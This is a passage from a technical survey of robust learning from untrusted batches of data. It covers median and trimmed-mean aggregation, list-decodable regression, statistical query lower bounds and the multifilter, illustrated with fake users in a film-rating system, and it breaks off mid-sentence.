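In the earlier model with one feature, four ratings per user and one star of noise, if 1,000 of 10,000 users report very high false values, the overall median is the 5,000th smallest value. That is the 55.6th percentile of the honest users and 0.07 stars above the truth. This error equals the floor for the problem, so no method can do better in the worst case. A trimmed mean that cuts a tenth from each end removes all the false values, but it also removes the 1,000 lowest honest users, which leaves an error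 of 0.11 stars.

With a fixed number of features, the theorems of Yin and colleagues give an error of order β/√n + 1/√(mn) for the trimmed mean and β/√n + 1/√(mn) + 1/n for the median, up to logarithms. The extra 1/n arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. An exponential waiting time with mean 1 has a median of 0.69, and the average of n such times has a median of about 1 − 1/(3n), which is 0.92 for n = 4 and 0.997 for n = 100. Adding machines does not reduce this bias, but the bias falls below the corruption term β/√n once n exceeds about 1/β², or 100 samples per machine for β = 0.1.

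The median theorem also requires the gradients to be at most moderately skewed. In an example with features of ±1 and Gaussian noise, Yin and colleagues bound the skewness by 480. With that bound and β = 0.1, the theorem would require more than 320,000 samples per machine. The true skewness at w* is only about 1.6, so the bound is much too pessimistic.

A more serious weakness is that the fakes can shift every coordinate at once. If each of 100 coordinates is off by 0.07 stars, the Euclidean error is √100 × 0.07 = 0.7 stars. The guarantees therefore include a factor of about √d for the median and d for the trimmed mean, where d is the number of coordinates.

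One remedy is a filter that Allouah and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper on federated learning. In each round, it computes the mean and covariance of the gradients, finds the direction in which they vary most, and reduces each gradient's weight according to its squared distance from the mean along that direction. It returns the mean from the round in which this greatest variance was smallest. Corrupt gradients that shift together in a new direction create unusual variance there, even if each coordinate looks normal. The filter needs an upper bound on the number of corrupt gradients, but not on the variance of the honest ones.

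Das and colleagues note that batch gradients also fit into an existing algorithm for robust regression with single samples. That algorithm needs of order d/β² good samples, and its running time is linear in the number of samples and features. Replacing sample gradients with batch gradients gives an error of order

C₃·√β·σ/√n,

where C₃ is the condition number of the inputs. They state this in a remark and do not write out a proof. For β = 0.1, n = 4 and C₃ = 1, the formula gives 0.16 stars before constants, and d does not appear in it. The result requires β to be at most of order 1/C₃², which is a strong condition if features are highly correlated. With the condition number of 99 from the example of superhero films and comics, it allows about one bad user in 10,000.

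Yin and colleagues tested the simpler methods on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which they divided among 40 machines. On 5 per cent of the machines, they replaced each label y with 9 − y. This corruption lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression model trained by ordinary averaging from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent. Accuracy was 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 per cent with the trimmed mean. The bad machines sent gradients of moderate size, so the methods did more than remove obvious outliers.

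To save communication, each machine can instead fit its own model and send only that model to the server, which takes the coordinate-wise median. Yin and colleagues proved that this one-round method matches the rate of median-based gradient descent for quadratic losses. However, each machine needs enough data to determine a model, so the method can't be used when each machine has only four ratings to fit 100 features.

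Yin and colleagues' theory allows bad machines to send any vector in any round. In the batch model, a fake batch only supplies data, and the learner computes the gradients. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) compares these two threats and concludes that arbitrary messages harm performance on new data more than corrupted data does. A guarantee against arbitrary messages also covers corrupted data, but it may be too pessimistic.

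### Why some errors scale with β and others with √β

The difference depends on how much we know about the tails of the honest data. Let s = σ/√n be the standard deviation of an honest batch average in some direction. If we know only the variance, a fraction β of honest batches could lie as far as s/√β from the mean, because that adds only β·(s/√β)² = s² to the variance. Fake batches can therefore lie at that distance and still be consistent with what we know, and they shift the mean by β·s/√β = √β·s.

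Under stronger assumptions, the fakes must lie closer to the centre, so the shift is smaller. If the fourth moment is bounded, they can lie at a distance of order s/β^(1/4), and the shift is of order β^(3/4)·s. If the tails are as thin as a Gaussian's, the distance is of order s√(log(1/β)) and the shift is of order β√(log(1/β))·s. For β = 0.01, ignoring constants, the shift is 0.1s with only bounded variance, 0.032s with a bounded fourth moment and 0.021s with Gaussian tails.

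Jain and Orlitsky get the nearly linear dependence on β without any assumption about tails because they work with frequencies. The fraction of a batch that falls in a set is an average of zeros and ones, which always has thin tails. Regression gradients can have heavy tails. Das and colleagues assume bounded fourth moments for the inputs and, in the simplest case, only a bounded variance for the noise, so their error scales with √β. They also cite a lower bound of order C₃√β·σ for single samples. This bound must come from distributions less well-behaved than the Gaussian, since an error of order β is possible for Gaussian data.

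For the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues assume that the gradients have exponentially thin tails. The median needs only a bound on third moments. Its error bound is still linear in β, because the median depends only on the middle of the distribution, which is close to Gaussian after averaging, but the bound has an extra 1/n term.

Knowing the exact variance also helps. If fakes at distance D make up a fraction β of the batches, they add about βD² to the variance. If we know what the variance should be to within β·log(1/β)/n, then D is at most of order √(log(1/β)/n), and the shift they cause is at most of order β√(log(1/β)/n). If we only know that the variance is at most 1/(4n), D can be as large as 1/(2√(βn)), and the shift can be of order √(β/n). For frequencies, we can get the exact variance from the mean, but in regression it depends on the unknown noise and inputs.

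The table is for a fixed σ and a fixed condition number. It leaves out constants, logarithms of m and n, and the ordinary sampling error.

| Method | Error due to corruption | Main requirement | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy filter (Konstantinov and colleagues) | β√(d/n), in excess risk | n well above d | Not known for linear classifiers |
| Batch deletion (Jain and Orlitsky) | β√(log(1/β)/n), in excess risk | about d/β² batches | For one feature |
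| Coordinate-wise median (Yin and colleagues) | β√(d/n) + √d/n, in the weights | bounded skewness | Yes |
| Trimmed mean (Yin and colleagues) | βd/√n, in the weights | thin tails, upper bound on β | Yes |
| Robust regression with batch gradients (Das and colleagues) | √(β/n), in the weights | β small relative to 1/C₃² | Yes |

### Discrete distributions: from exponential to polynomial time

Researchers have made the most progress on efficiency for the original task, estimating how often each of K possible items occurs. The algorithms of Qiao and Valiant achieve an error of order β/√n, but they take time exponential in either K or n. Efficiency is difficult because total variation distance involves all 2ᴷ subsets of the items.

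Chen, Li and Moitra (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, gave a series of polynomial-time algorithms whose errors approach the optimum. They used the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a hard search with a convex problem that a computer can solve. According to Kamath and colleagues, the error depends on which moments the method uses. With second moments only, the error is of order √(β/n). With moments up to order t, it is of order β^(1−1/t)·√(t/n), but the convex problem grows with t. Reaching β√(log(1/β)/n) takes t of order log(1/β), which makes the running time quasi-polynomial, slightly more than polynomial.

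Chen and colleagues also showed how to use prior knowledge about the shape of a distribution, such as smoothness or a single peak. For most natural shapes, the amount of data needed then grows only as a power of log K. At about the same time, Jain and Orlitsky reached the error β√(log(1/β)/n) in polynomial time for general distributions. Their algorithm uses semidefinite programming, another kind of convex optimisation, to find subsets with high corruption scores without listing every subset.

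Kamath and colleagues later matched this error with a new method that also guarantees person-level differential privacy, which limits how much the output's probabilities can change when one person's entire batch is replaced. The parameter ε measures the possible privacy loss, so smaller values are safer.

Kamath and colleagues' algorithm tries to keep all but a fraction β of the batches and replace the rest. The completed data must have nearly the covariance that their mean predicts, which is the check on exact variance described above. This requirement covers all 2ᴷ subsets, but they prove that a single matrix condition of polynomial size can replace it. For privacy, they score each candidate distribution by the number of batches one would have to discard to make the data consistent with it. Changing one person's batch changes this score by at most one, so a random choice that favours low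 scores reveals little about anyone.

For a target error a, the strictest form of privacy requires a number of people of order

K/(a²n) + K/(a√n·ε) + K/ε,

up to logarithms. With K = 1,000 words, n = 100, a = 0.02 and ε = 1, the terms are 25,000, 5,000 and 1,000. The first is what one would need without privacy, so privacy adds about a quarter. The same private algorithm tolerates a small fraction β of completely corrupt batches, provided that a is at least a constant times β√(log(1/β)/n). For β = 0.01 and n = 100, this expression is 0.002 before the constant.

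The factor √(log(1/β)) separates these algorithms from the information-theoretic limit. A statistical query lower bound by Kamath and colleagues is evidence that no efficient algorithm can remove it. Under this bound, algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages would need very many queries or very accurate ones to do so. Most known methods for robust estimation fit this description, but the bound does not rule out other kinds of algorithm. It also concerns frequencies, so it does not directly limit the accuracy of linear regression.

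### When the good sources differ slightly

Real users differ, and in frequency estimation a drift of up to η among the honest sources adds an error of order η. The algorithms of Jain and Orlitsky and of Kamath and colleagues do no worse than that, though the private algorithm of Kamath and colleagues must be given the size of the drift in advance.

In regression, random differences between honest users do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose each user's weights scatter around w* with standard deviation η in every direction, and the features are uncorrelated with unit variance. At w*, this scatter adds about η² to the variance σ²/n of a batch gradient in any direction. A method that relies on this variance then has an error of order √β·√(σ²/n + η²). If σ is one star and η is 0.1 stars, the two terms are equal at n = 100, and much longer batches help little. If all honest users instead differ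 from w* by η in the same direction, the estimate shifts by the full η.

Differences in the inputs can be worse, even if all honest users agree on every label. Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, proved that no algorithm can then reliably find one classifier that is accurate for every honest user. Suppose two users watch only the same obscure film, and everyone else watches only a popular one. One of the two gives the obscure film a thumbs up in every sample, and the other gives it a thumbs down. If one of them is lying, an algorithm cannot tell which, even with unlimited data, so any single classifier fails completely for the honest one with probability at least one half.

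The error in this example is small when averaged over all users, but a larger attack can increase it. If 1,000 honest users watch only the obscure film, and 1,000 fake users do the same but give the opposite label, the learner can only guess. A wrong guess gives an average error of 1,000/9,000, or 11.1 per cent, over the honest users. This equals the limit for single samples and does not fall as n grows. The methods above avoid this problem because they assume that all good users draw their films from one distribution, so a film watched by some honest users also appears in the batches of others.

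Qiao showed that learning is still possible if each user can receive a different classifier. The algorithm finds a classifier that fits all the data of at least 90 per cent of the remaining users, tests it on each of them, and assigns it to those for whom it works. It repeats this with the others until fakes could make up more than a tenth of the group, then learns for each remaining user separately. When m is at most of order d, the users together need about (βm + log m) times as much data as a single user would. With m = d = 100 and β = 0.05, this is a factor of about 10 before constants, compared with 100 if everyone learns alone. But the algorithm searches through subsets of users, which takes exponential time, and Qiao conjectures that no polynomial-time algorithm can succeed with so little data.

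For gradient methods, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how differences between honest sources reduce the tolerable amount of corruption. Let gᵢ be the gradient of source i's average loss, and g the mean of these gradients over the honest sources. Their condition, called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, is

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

at every possible w, where the average is over honest sources. Earlier work usually set B = 0, but this fails even for simple least squares. Take two honest sources with one sample each, (x, y) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their gradients at w are w and 0, so the average squared difference from the mean is w²/4, which has no upper limit. The new condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

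Under this condition, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

β < 1/(2 + B²).

The limit is one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1 and one quarter for B² = 2. Below it, the excess loss is at least

(1/(8μ)) · βG²/(1 − (2 + B²)β),

where μ is the smallest curvature of the average honest loss. With β = 0.1 and μ = G = 1, this is 0.016 for B = 0 and 0.125 for B² = 7, and at B² = 8 there is no finite guarantee.

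The proof uses honest sources whose data differ in how informative they are. Suppose most users hardly ever watch animation, so their ratings provide almost no information about its weight. A fraction β of users watch a lot of it and their ratings support one value, while the ratings of another fraction β support a different value. Either group could be fake, and the honest majority's ratings can't settle which, so the learner must in effect choose between two groups of equal size.

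Experiments show a similar effect. Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with 10 honest workers, each holding images of only one digit. Four standard aggregation rules, including the median and the trimmed mean, failed once more than a quarter of the workers were corrupt.

Small batches can differ greatly by this measure even if they all come from one distribution. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs with unit variance, B² is about (d + 1)/n. With d = 100 and n = 4 this is 25, and the breakdown point would be 3.7 per cent, well below the 10 per cent in the running example. Learning is still possible because the impossibility proof relies on carefully arranged differences between sources, whereas good batches differ only by chance. At w*, the total variance of a good batch's gradient is dσ²/n = 25, but the variance in any single direction is only σ²/n = 0.25. The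 2025 paper by Allouah and colleagues therefore bounds the differences separately in each direction.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extended the (G, B) analysis to workers who estimate their gradients from random samples in each round. Let s² be the variance of that estimate, and suppose the squared error of the server's aggregation rule is at most κ times the average squared spread of the honest vectors. The resulting error floor, measured by the squared gradient, is of order

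κ(G² + s²)/(1 − κB²).

No rule can have κ below β/(1 − 2β), which is 0.125 for β = 0.1. The s² term disappears if each worker sends a running average of its past gradients, which is called momentum. Ruan and colleagues proved that these algorithms cannot avoid the remaining term, κG²/(1 − κB²). Momentum helps because it averages over new random samples in every round. A user who has supplied only four ratings has no new samples to draw, so momentum cannot remove the sampling error of a small batch.

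## What can be learned when most batches are bad?

Suppose only a quarter of the 10,000 users are honest, so α = 1/4, and the honest users add a star to horror films. The adversary divides the other 7,500 accounts into three equal groups. One group subtracts a star from horror films, another adds a star to animated films, and the last subtracts a star from animated films. Each group otherwise behaves as honest users with those tastes would.

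The data now contain four populations of equal size, and they would look the same whichever one were honest. A learner that returns one vector can be right in at most one of the four cases. As with two equal groups at β = 1/2, more data cannot show which group is honest, and the error of a single answer has no upper limit. Raghavendra and Yau (2019) note in *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* that, in general, the data can be consistent with 1/α different linear functions.

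### Returning a list

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, suggested that symmetries like this one might be the only real obstacle. If so, a learner could still narrow the possibilities down to a few. They adopted a goal called list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues had introduced for clustering in 2008. The learner must return at most L answers, at least one of which is within a distance r of the truth. The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder may return several candidates for a badly damaged message.

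The list needs about 1/α entries. In the example, the data are the same whichever of the four vectors is the true one, so the list must contain an entry close to each. If the four vectors are more than 2r apart, no entry can be within r of two of them. A randomized learner could leave some out, but to succeed with probability 0.99 whichever vector is true, it needs at least 3.96 entries on average.

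A list of order 1/α is also often long enough. Each candidate needs support from a fraction of order α of the samples, so if the supporting sets hardly overlap, there can be only about 1/α candidates.

### The first efficient results, for means

Charikar and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for estimating a mean in many dimensions when most of the data are bad. Bad points that resemble the good ones can shift the estimate only a little, and bad points that differ a lot form separate clusters. The algorithm solves a convex optimisation problem whose optimal value would be low if all the data were good. If the value is high, the algorithm uses the solution to find and remove the points responsible.

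If the variance of the good data is at most σ² in every direction, the best entry has an error of order σ/√α, up to logarithms. The value of σ/√α is 2σ for α = 1/4 and 10σ for α = 1/100. As in the earlier argument for √β, a variance bound alone allows a fraction α of the good points to lie σ/√α from the mean. Chen, Compton and colleagues (*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, 2025) point out that the usual methods cannot distinguish the good distribution from a selected part of it that has probability α.

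For Gaussian data with unit variance, the error can be as low as order √log(1/α), but no lower if the length of the list is polynomial in 1/α. Chen and colleagues showed that a longer list can achieve any error ε, and that the necessary length is

exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/ε²)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula. If we set the constant to 1 and α to 1/4, an error of 1 takes about 7 entries, an error of 0.5 takes about 2,200, and an error of 0.1 takes more than 10⁸³. Greater accuracy is therefore possible in principle but quickly becomes unaffordable.

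### Regression from single samples

Researchers first studied regression with a corrupted majority for n = 1. In *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) showed that an adversary can force the obvious method, listing every vector that fits a fraction α of the samples, to produce a list exponentially long in d.

For example, suppose α = 1/4, there is no noise and there are 100 features. The adversary submits films that each have exactly one feature, and labels half of the films with each feature 0 and the other half 1. Any vector of 100 zeros and ones then fits half of the adversary's samples, which is 3/8 of the data. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such vectors.

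Many of these vectors fit nearly the same samples. If we change one entry of a vector, it still fits 99 per cent of the adversary's samples that it fit before. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, exclude such cases by accepting a vector w only if some set containing a fraction α/2 of all the samples meets two conditions. Nearly all labels in the set must lie within about σ√log(1/α) of w's predictions, and any vector further than γ from w must fit at most a fraction α/20 of the set that closely.

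If two accepted vectors are more than γ apart, their supporting sets can share very few samples. With α = 1/4, each set contains an eighth of the data, and two such sets share at most a fortieth of their samples. Sixteen of these sets would cover more than 1.6 times the dataset, which is impossible. The learner can therefore keep a list of fewer than 4/α accepted vectors, all more than γ apart, such that every accepted vector is within γ of one on the list.

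The distance γ determines the accuracy. For Gaussian inputs with unit variance, a vector at distance γ from w* makes errors with a standard deviation of at least γ. It still fits an honest sample to within σ√log(1/α) with probability of about σ√log(1/α)/γ. This probability must be below order α, so γ, and therefore the error of the best entry, is of order

σ√log(1/α)/α.

The method needs on the order of d/α³ samples. With d = 100 and α = 1/4, that is 6,400 samples, ignoring constant factors, of which 1,600 are honest. However, the learner must search through subsets of the data, so the result shows what is possible with unlimited computing time.

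Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that this error is close to the best possible. If d is large enough, no algorithm whose list is polynomial in 1/α can guarantee an error far below

σ/(α√log(1/α)),

even with unlimited data. Roughly, this is because the adversary can make the labels look like pure noise. Suppose w* has length ρ, so that its predictions vary over a range of about ρ, and the adversary arranges for the labels to be spread over this range whatever the film. Any vector of length ρ then fits about a fraction σ/ρ of the samples to within the noise. If σ/ρ is at least α, the honest samples could be the ones that fit any of these vectors. With σ = 0.1 stars and α = 0.1, this happens at a length of about one star.

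A longer list helps very little. If it may have up to (1/α)ᵏ entries, the lower bound falls only by a factor of √k. For α = 0.1, going from 100 entries to 100 million cuts the bound in half.

These limits are severe for film ratings, which only run from one to five stars. With σ equal to one star and α = 1/4, the upper bound is 4.7 stars and the lower bound is 3.4 stars, ignoring constants. A list learned from single samples is useful only if the noise is well below α times the size of the effects we want to learn.

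### Why the inputs must be spread out

The argument above used Gaussian inputs, and some condition on the inputs is necessary. Karmalkar and colleagues identified this condition as anti-concentration. Without noise, it requires that for every nonzero vector v, the probability that x·v = 0 is below α. Two vectors that differ by v make the same prediction whenever x·v = 0, so they fit those samples equally well.

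Suppose 100 independent features each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. Honest labels always equal the same feature, but we do not know which one. With α = 1/4, the adversary submits films from the same distribution and gives each one a random label from the three wrong values. In the combined data, every film is then equally likely to have any of the four labels. Each of the 100 features matches the label in exactly a quarter of the samples, so the list needs 100 entries. With d features, it needs d entries, even with no noise and unlimited data. The same attack works at α = 1/2 for yes-or-no features such as genre.

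### Algorithms for single samples

Karmalkar and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed α. Raghavendra and Yau independently found a similar one at the same time. Both algorithms use the sum-of-squares method.

The idea is simplest without noise or limits on computing time. Call a set of samples soluble if it contains a fraction α of the data and one linear function fits every sample in it. Karmalkar and colleagues choose a probability distribution over soluble sets that uses all samples as evenly as possible. A random set from this distribution contains, on average, at least a fraction α of the honest samples. If it contained fewer, we could make the distribution more even by sometimes choosing the honest set itself. When a set contains enough honest samples, anti-concentration ensures that w* is the only linear function that fits it. Drawing about 1/α random sets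 is then enough to get such a set with high probability.

Finding this distribution directly would take too long, so the efficient algorithm computes a pseudo-distribution, which behaves like a probability distribution in calculations with polynomials of limited degree. For each sample, the algorithm averages the linear functions that belong to the sets containing that sample. It then picks about 1/α samples at random and returns their averages as the list.

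The algorithm needs many samples and a long running time because it must express anti-concentration through polynomials. It needs a polynomial that equals 1 at zero and is small almost everywhere else, and the required degree grows as a power of 1/α. This degree appears in the exponent of both the sample size and the running time.

Raghavendra and Yau instead extract candidates by repeatedly updating the pseudo-distribution as if a particular sample were honest, until the pseudo-distribution concentrates on a single vector. The table shows the guarantees for Gaussian inputs, where ‖w*‖ is the length of w*. The guarantee listed for the algorithm of Karmalkar and colleagues is for the case where ‖w*‖ is at most 1 and the extra error is a fixed small constant.

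| Work | Samples | Running time | List length | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karmalkar and colleagues | (d/α)^O(1/α⁴) | (d/α)^O(1/α⁸) | O(1/α) | O(σ/α) + a small constant |
| Raghavendra and Yau | d^O(1/α⁴) | d^O(1/α⁸) · (‖w*‖/σ)^log(1/α) | O((‖w*‖/σ)^log(1/α)) | O(σ/α^(3/2)) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | O(d/α³) | not efficient | O(1/α) | O(σ√log(1/α)/α) |

These algorithms are only technically polynomial in d. For α = 1/4, 1/α⁴ is 256. With d = 100 and a hidden constant of 1, the first sample size in the table would be 400²⁵⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁶, compared with 6,400 for the inefficient method.

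### Evidence that the difficulty is real

Diakonikolas and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could close this gap. They answered this for statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which have no access to individual samples. Such an algorithm chooses a function of a sample with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data distribution to within a tolerance τ. It can then repeat this with other functions. Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² samples, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires about 10,000 samples.

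The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a vector w* of length at most 1 and noise with a standard deviation of at most α. Suppose an SQ algorithm returns a list with an entry within 1/4 of w*. If d is large enough, the algorithm must either make a number of queries that is exponential in a power of d, return a list that is exponentially long in the same sense, or use a query with a tolerance of at most

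d^(−Ω(1/√α))/σ,

where Ω hides a positive constant. Unless the noise is extremely small, such a precise query would take a number of samples of order d to a power that grows with 1/√α.

In the proof, w* points in one of a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Let v be the direction of w*, and scale the labels so that honest ones have variance 1. Among honest samples with a given label y, the inputs are standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to v. Along v, they are bunched around ρy with variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the length of w*, and this bunching reveals v.

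The adversary hides the honest samples' shift along v by adding bad samples with the same label. If the honest samples average 0.8 along v and make up a quarter of the samples with that label, the bad ones can average about −0.27, which brings the overall mean to zero. The adversary can also match the variance and higher moments of a standard Gaussian, for a total on the order of 1/√α moments. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that suitable bad samples exist but did not construct them explicitly.

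Honest inputs with extreme labels are further from the centre, so the adversary needs a larger share of the samples at those labels to hide them. It therefore spreads its labels more widely than the honest ones. For α = 1/4, a quarter of all samples are honest, and their share falls from half at label 0 to 11 per cent at label 2 and 2 per cent at label 3.

After this, only high moments contain information about v, and simple averages such as means and correlations do not. Suppose the first eight moments match. With d = 100 features, two random directions typically have a correlation of about 1/√100 = 0.1, and the remaining signal is of order 0.1⁹. Detecting it requires a tolerance of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a billion samples, ignoring constants. With d = 10,000, the same calculation gives 10¹⁸ samples.

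The SQ model covers many methods, including spectral methods, moment methods and many kinds of local search. Under some technical assumptions, the result also extends to tests based on low-degree polynomials. The SQ model does not cover algorithms that use the exact values of individual samples, which can be much more powerful. The standard example is finding a hidden subset of bits from labels that give whether the sum of those bits is odd or even. SQ algorithms need either exponentially many queries or extremely precise ones for this, but Gaussian elimination solves it quickly if the labels have no errors. The lower bound is therefore strong evidence that regression with a corrupted majority is hard, but not a proof for all algorithms.

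The bound also does not rule out an algorithm much faster than the known ones. For α = 1/100, the exponent in the lower bound is of order 10, while 1/α⁴ is 100 million. The theorem applies only to single samples, and Das and colleagues found the first polynomial-time algorithm for batches.

### Choosing one entry from the list

Charikar and colleagues use the term "semi-verified model" for learning with a small amount of trusted data. They note that about log L trusted samples should be enough to choose among L candidates. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives the number of trusted samples as roughly log(1/α).

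Conversely, if k trusted samples are enough to learn the answer, we can draw about (1/α)ᵏ random groups of k samples from the untrusted data and learn an answer from each group as if it were trusted. At least one group is likely to contain only honest samples. With α = 1/4 and k = 3, this produces a list on the order of 64 answers.

For regression, Jain and colleagues proved a precise version. Suppose a list of L vectors contains one within distance r of the correct vector for a source. Given a number of fresh samples from that source of order

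max(1, σ²/r²) · log(L/δ),

their algorithm returns an entry within a distance of order r, with probability at least 1 − δ. The expected squared prediction error is then at most σ² plus a term of order r².

The algorithm compares two distant entries, w and w′, at a time. It splits the fresh samples into groups and computes the average of

(w·x − y) · (x·(w − w′))

in each. If w is nearly correct, the expected value is close to zero. If w′ is nearly correct, it is roughly ‖w − w′‖² or more. The algorithm takes the median over the groups, discards w if the median is above ‖w − w′‖²/4, and otherwise discards w′. It stops when all remaining entries are close together. A list of 100 needs at most 99 comparisons, and the same samples serve for all of them.

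For a list of 100 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is log 2,000 ≈ 7.6. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 8 samples if r = σ and about 31 if r = σ/2.

The constants in the proof are much larger. For Gaussian inputs with unit variance and r = σ/2, each group needs 144 samples. A standard tail bound shows that 61 groups are enough to keep each comparison's failure probability below 0.0005, so the total is 8,784 samples. With that many, the proof only guarantees a list entry within 13r, or 6.5 stars if σ is one star. With 100 features, ordinary least squares on the same 8,784 trusted samples would have an error of about 0.1 stars without needing the list. The theorem is valuable because the number of samples does not depend on the number of features, d, so selection does better than least squares when there are enough features.

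A simpler rule is to choose the entry with the smallest squared error on the fresh samples. Suppose the inputs and noise are Gaussian, the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, and the list contains w* itself. For one wrong entry at distance D, the probability that it has a smaller error than w* on s samples is at most

½ · (1 + D²/(4σ²))^(−s/2).

Adding this up over 99 wrong entries gives the number of samples that keeps the total risk below 5 per cent:

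| Distance of every wrong entry from w* | Fresh samples needed for a list of 100 |
|---|---|
| σ | 62 |
| 2σ | 20 |
| 4σ | 9 |

At a distance of 2σ, a list of 10,000 would need 34 samples instead of 20. Jain and colleagues used this simpler rule in simulations with 100 features and new batches of 4 or 8 samples, and it worked better than the algorithm in their theorem.

With batches, the fresh samples can be ratings held out from a user's own batch, which Das and colleagues point out is not possible with single samples. The choice shows which vector fits that user, but not whether the user is honest. If a fake account supplies the held-out ratings, the rule will select that account's vector. This does no harm when predicting each user's own ratings, but identifying w* requires a source we already trust.

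## How do batches make learning from a corrupted majority efficient?

Das and colleagues use batches to avoid the computational difficulty of learning from single samples. Their algorithm fits one vector to a set of batches and measures how much the batch gradients vary at that vector. If the gradients vary more than those of good batches could, the set must contain conflicting sources, so the algorithm splits it and repeats the process on each part.

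### Why the gradients reveal a wrong answer

Suppose we fit w by least squares to all the batches, good and bad. At the minimum, the gradients of all the batches average to zero. The good batches on their own have an expected gradient of

Σ(w − w*),

where Σ is the matrix of average products of pairs of features. If the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, this is simply the error w − w*. When w is wrong, the good batches therefore have a nonzero average gradient, and the bad batches cancel it with gradients in the opposite direction.

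This disagreement adds to the variance. A fraction α of the batches have gradients centred at a distance ‖Σ(w − w*)‖ from the overall average, so along that direction the variance over all batches is at least about

α‖Σ(w − w*)‖².

Good batches also differ from one another by chance. The gradient of a single good sample has a variance of order σ² + ‖Σ(w − w*)‖², because the noise and the error in w both contribute to the residual. Averaging n independent samples divides this by n, so the variance among good batches is only of order

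(σ² + ‖Σ(w − w*)‖²)/n.

If the first quantity is much larger than the second, the set contains more variation than good batches can explain.

The exact condition is easy to work out for independent Gaussian features with unit variance. Let D be the length of w − w*. Along the direction of the error, the variance among good batches is (σ² + 2D²)/n, which is smaller than αD² when

(nα − 2)·D² > σ².

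For α = 0.1, this requires more than 20 samples per batch. The gap exists for every error above 0.35σ with n = 100, and for every error above 0.10σ with n = 1,000. With n = 1, the left side is negative, so the gap never exists. A larger error in w doesn't help because it increases both variances, and more sources don't help because neither variance depends on the number of batches.

In the previous section's example, four equal groups of users add or subtract a star for horror or for animation, and only those who add one for horror are honest. Pooled least squares gives both genres a weight of zero. Along the horror direction, the gradients of the four groups centre on −1, 1, 0 and 0. If the features are Gaussian and the noise has a standard deviation of one star, the variances in that direction are:

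| Ratings per user | Variance over all users | Variance over honest users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

When each user gives one rating, the mixture of four groups looks no more varied than the honest users alone, but when each gives 100, the mixture's variance is about 17 times that of the honest users.

### From one set of batches to a list of answers

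The algorithm gives every batch a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 1. For each weighted set, it finds a stationary point w, where the weighted average of the gradients is close to zero. It then finds the direction in which the batch gradients at w vary most and computes the component of each batch's gradient along that direction.

If the variance of these numbers is more than about log²(2/α) times what good batches could produce, the algorithm passes them to the multifilter, which returns one or two new weighted sets. It discards any new set whose total weight is below αm/2, since such a set cannot contain most of the good batches, and processes the others the same way. If the variance is small enough, it adds w to the list and stops working on the set.

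In the example, if the batches are long enough to separate the groups clearly, the first split might divide the honest horror fans from the other three groups. Least squares on the honest group then gives the right vector, and the algorithm adds it to the list because the variance within that group is small. The other three groups still disagree about animation, so the algorithm keeps splitting them and ends with four vectors, one for each group.

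Small variance guarantees accuracy only if the set still contains most of the good batches. Suppose the good batches keep at least three quarters of their original weight. At least half of them must then have a weight of 1/2 or more, which is enough for the earlier lower bound to hold up to a constant factor. For uncorrelated features with unit variance, and ignoring constants, small variance means that

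αD² ≤ log²(2/α)·(σ² + D²)/n.

If n is at least 2·log²(2/α)/α, the term with D² on the right is at most αD²/2. Subtracting it from both sides gives

D ≤ √2·σ·log(2/α)/√(nα).

Batches must therefore be long enough for the subtraction to leave a positive term on the left-hand side. Beyond that length, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the batch length n grows.

### How the multifilter splits a set

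Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard developed this version of the multifilter in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) to estimate means when most points are bad. Ordinary filters remove points far from the median, which is reasonable when most data are good. With a corrupted majority, the good batches may be a small cluster far from the median, and an ordinary filter would delete them.

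The multifilter receives one number per batch, scaled here for simplicity so that the variance among good batches is at most 1. It first finds an interval with at most a fraction α/8 of the weight on each side, then computes the variance inside that interval.

If the variance inside the interval is moderate, batches outside it must be causing most of the excess variance. The interval leaves out at most a fraction α/4 of the weight, so most good batches are in or near it. The routine reduces each batch's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the interval, and the farthest batch gets a weight of zero. The reductions are gradual because the good data may have heavy tails, and a sharp cut-off could remove too many good batches that lie far out.

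If the variance inside is large, there may be several clusters, and any of them could be the good one. The routine then chooses a point t and a margin R and creates two overlapping sets. One contains every batch with a value of at least t − R, and the other contains every batch with a value below t + R. Wherever the good batches are centred, at least one of the sets includes everything within R of that centre. By Chebyshev's inequality, the good batches lose at most a fraction 2/R² of their weight in that set. (The 2 allows for earlier changes to the weights.) The routine also requires each set to lose at least a fraction

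48·log₂(2/α)/R²

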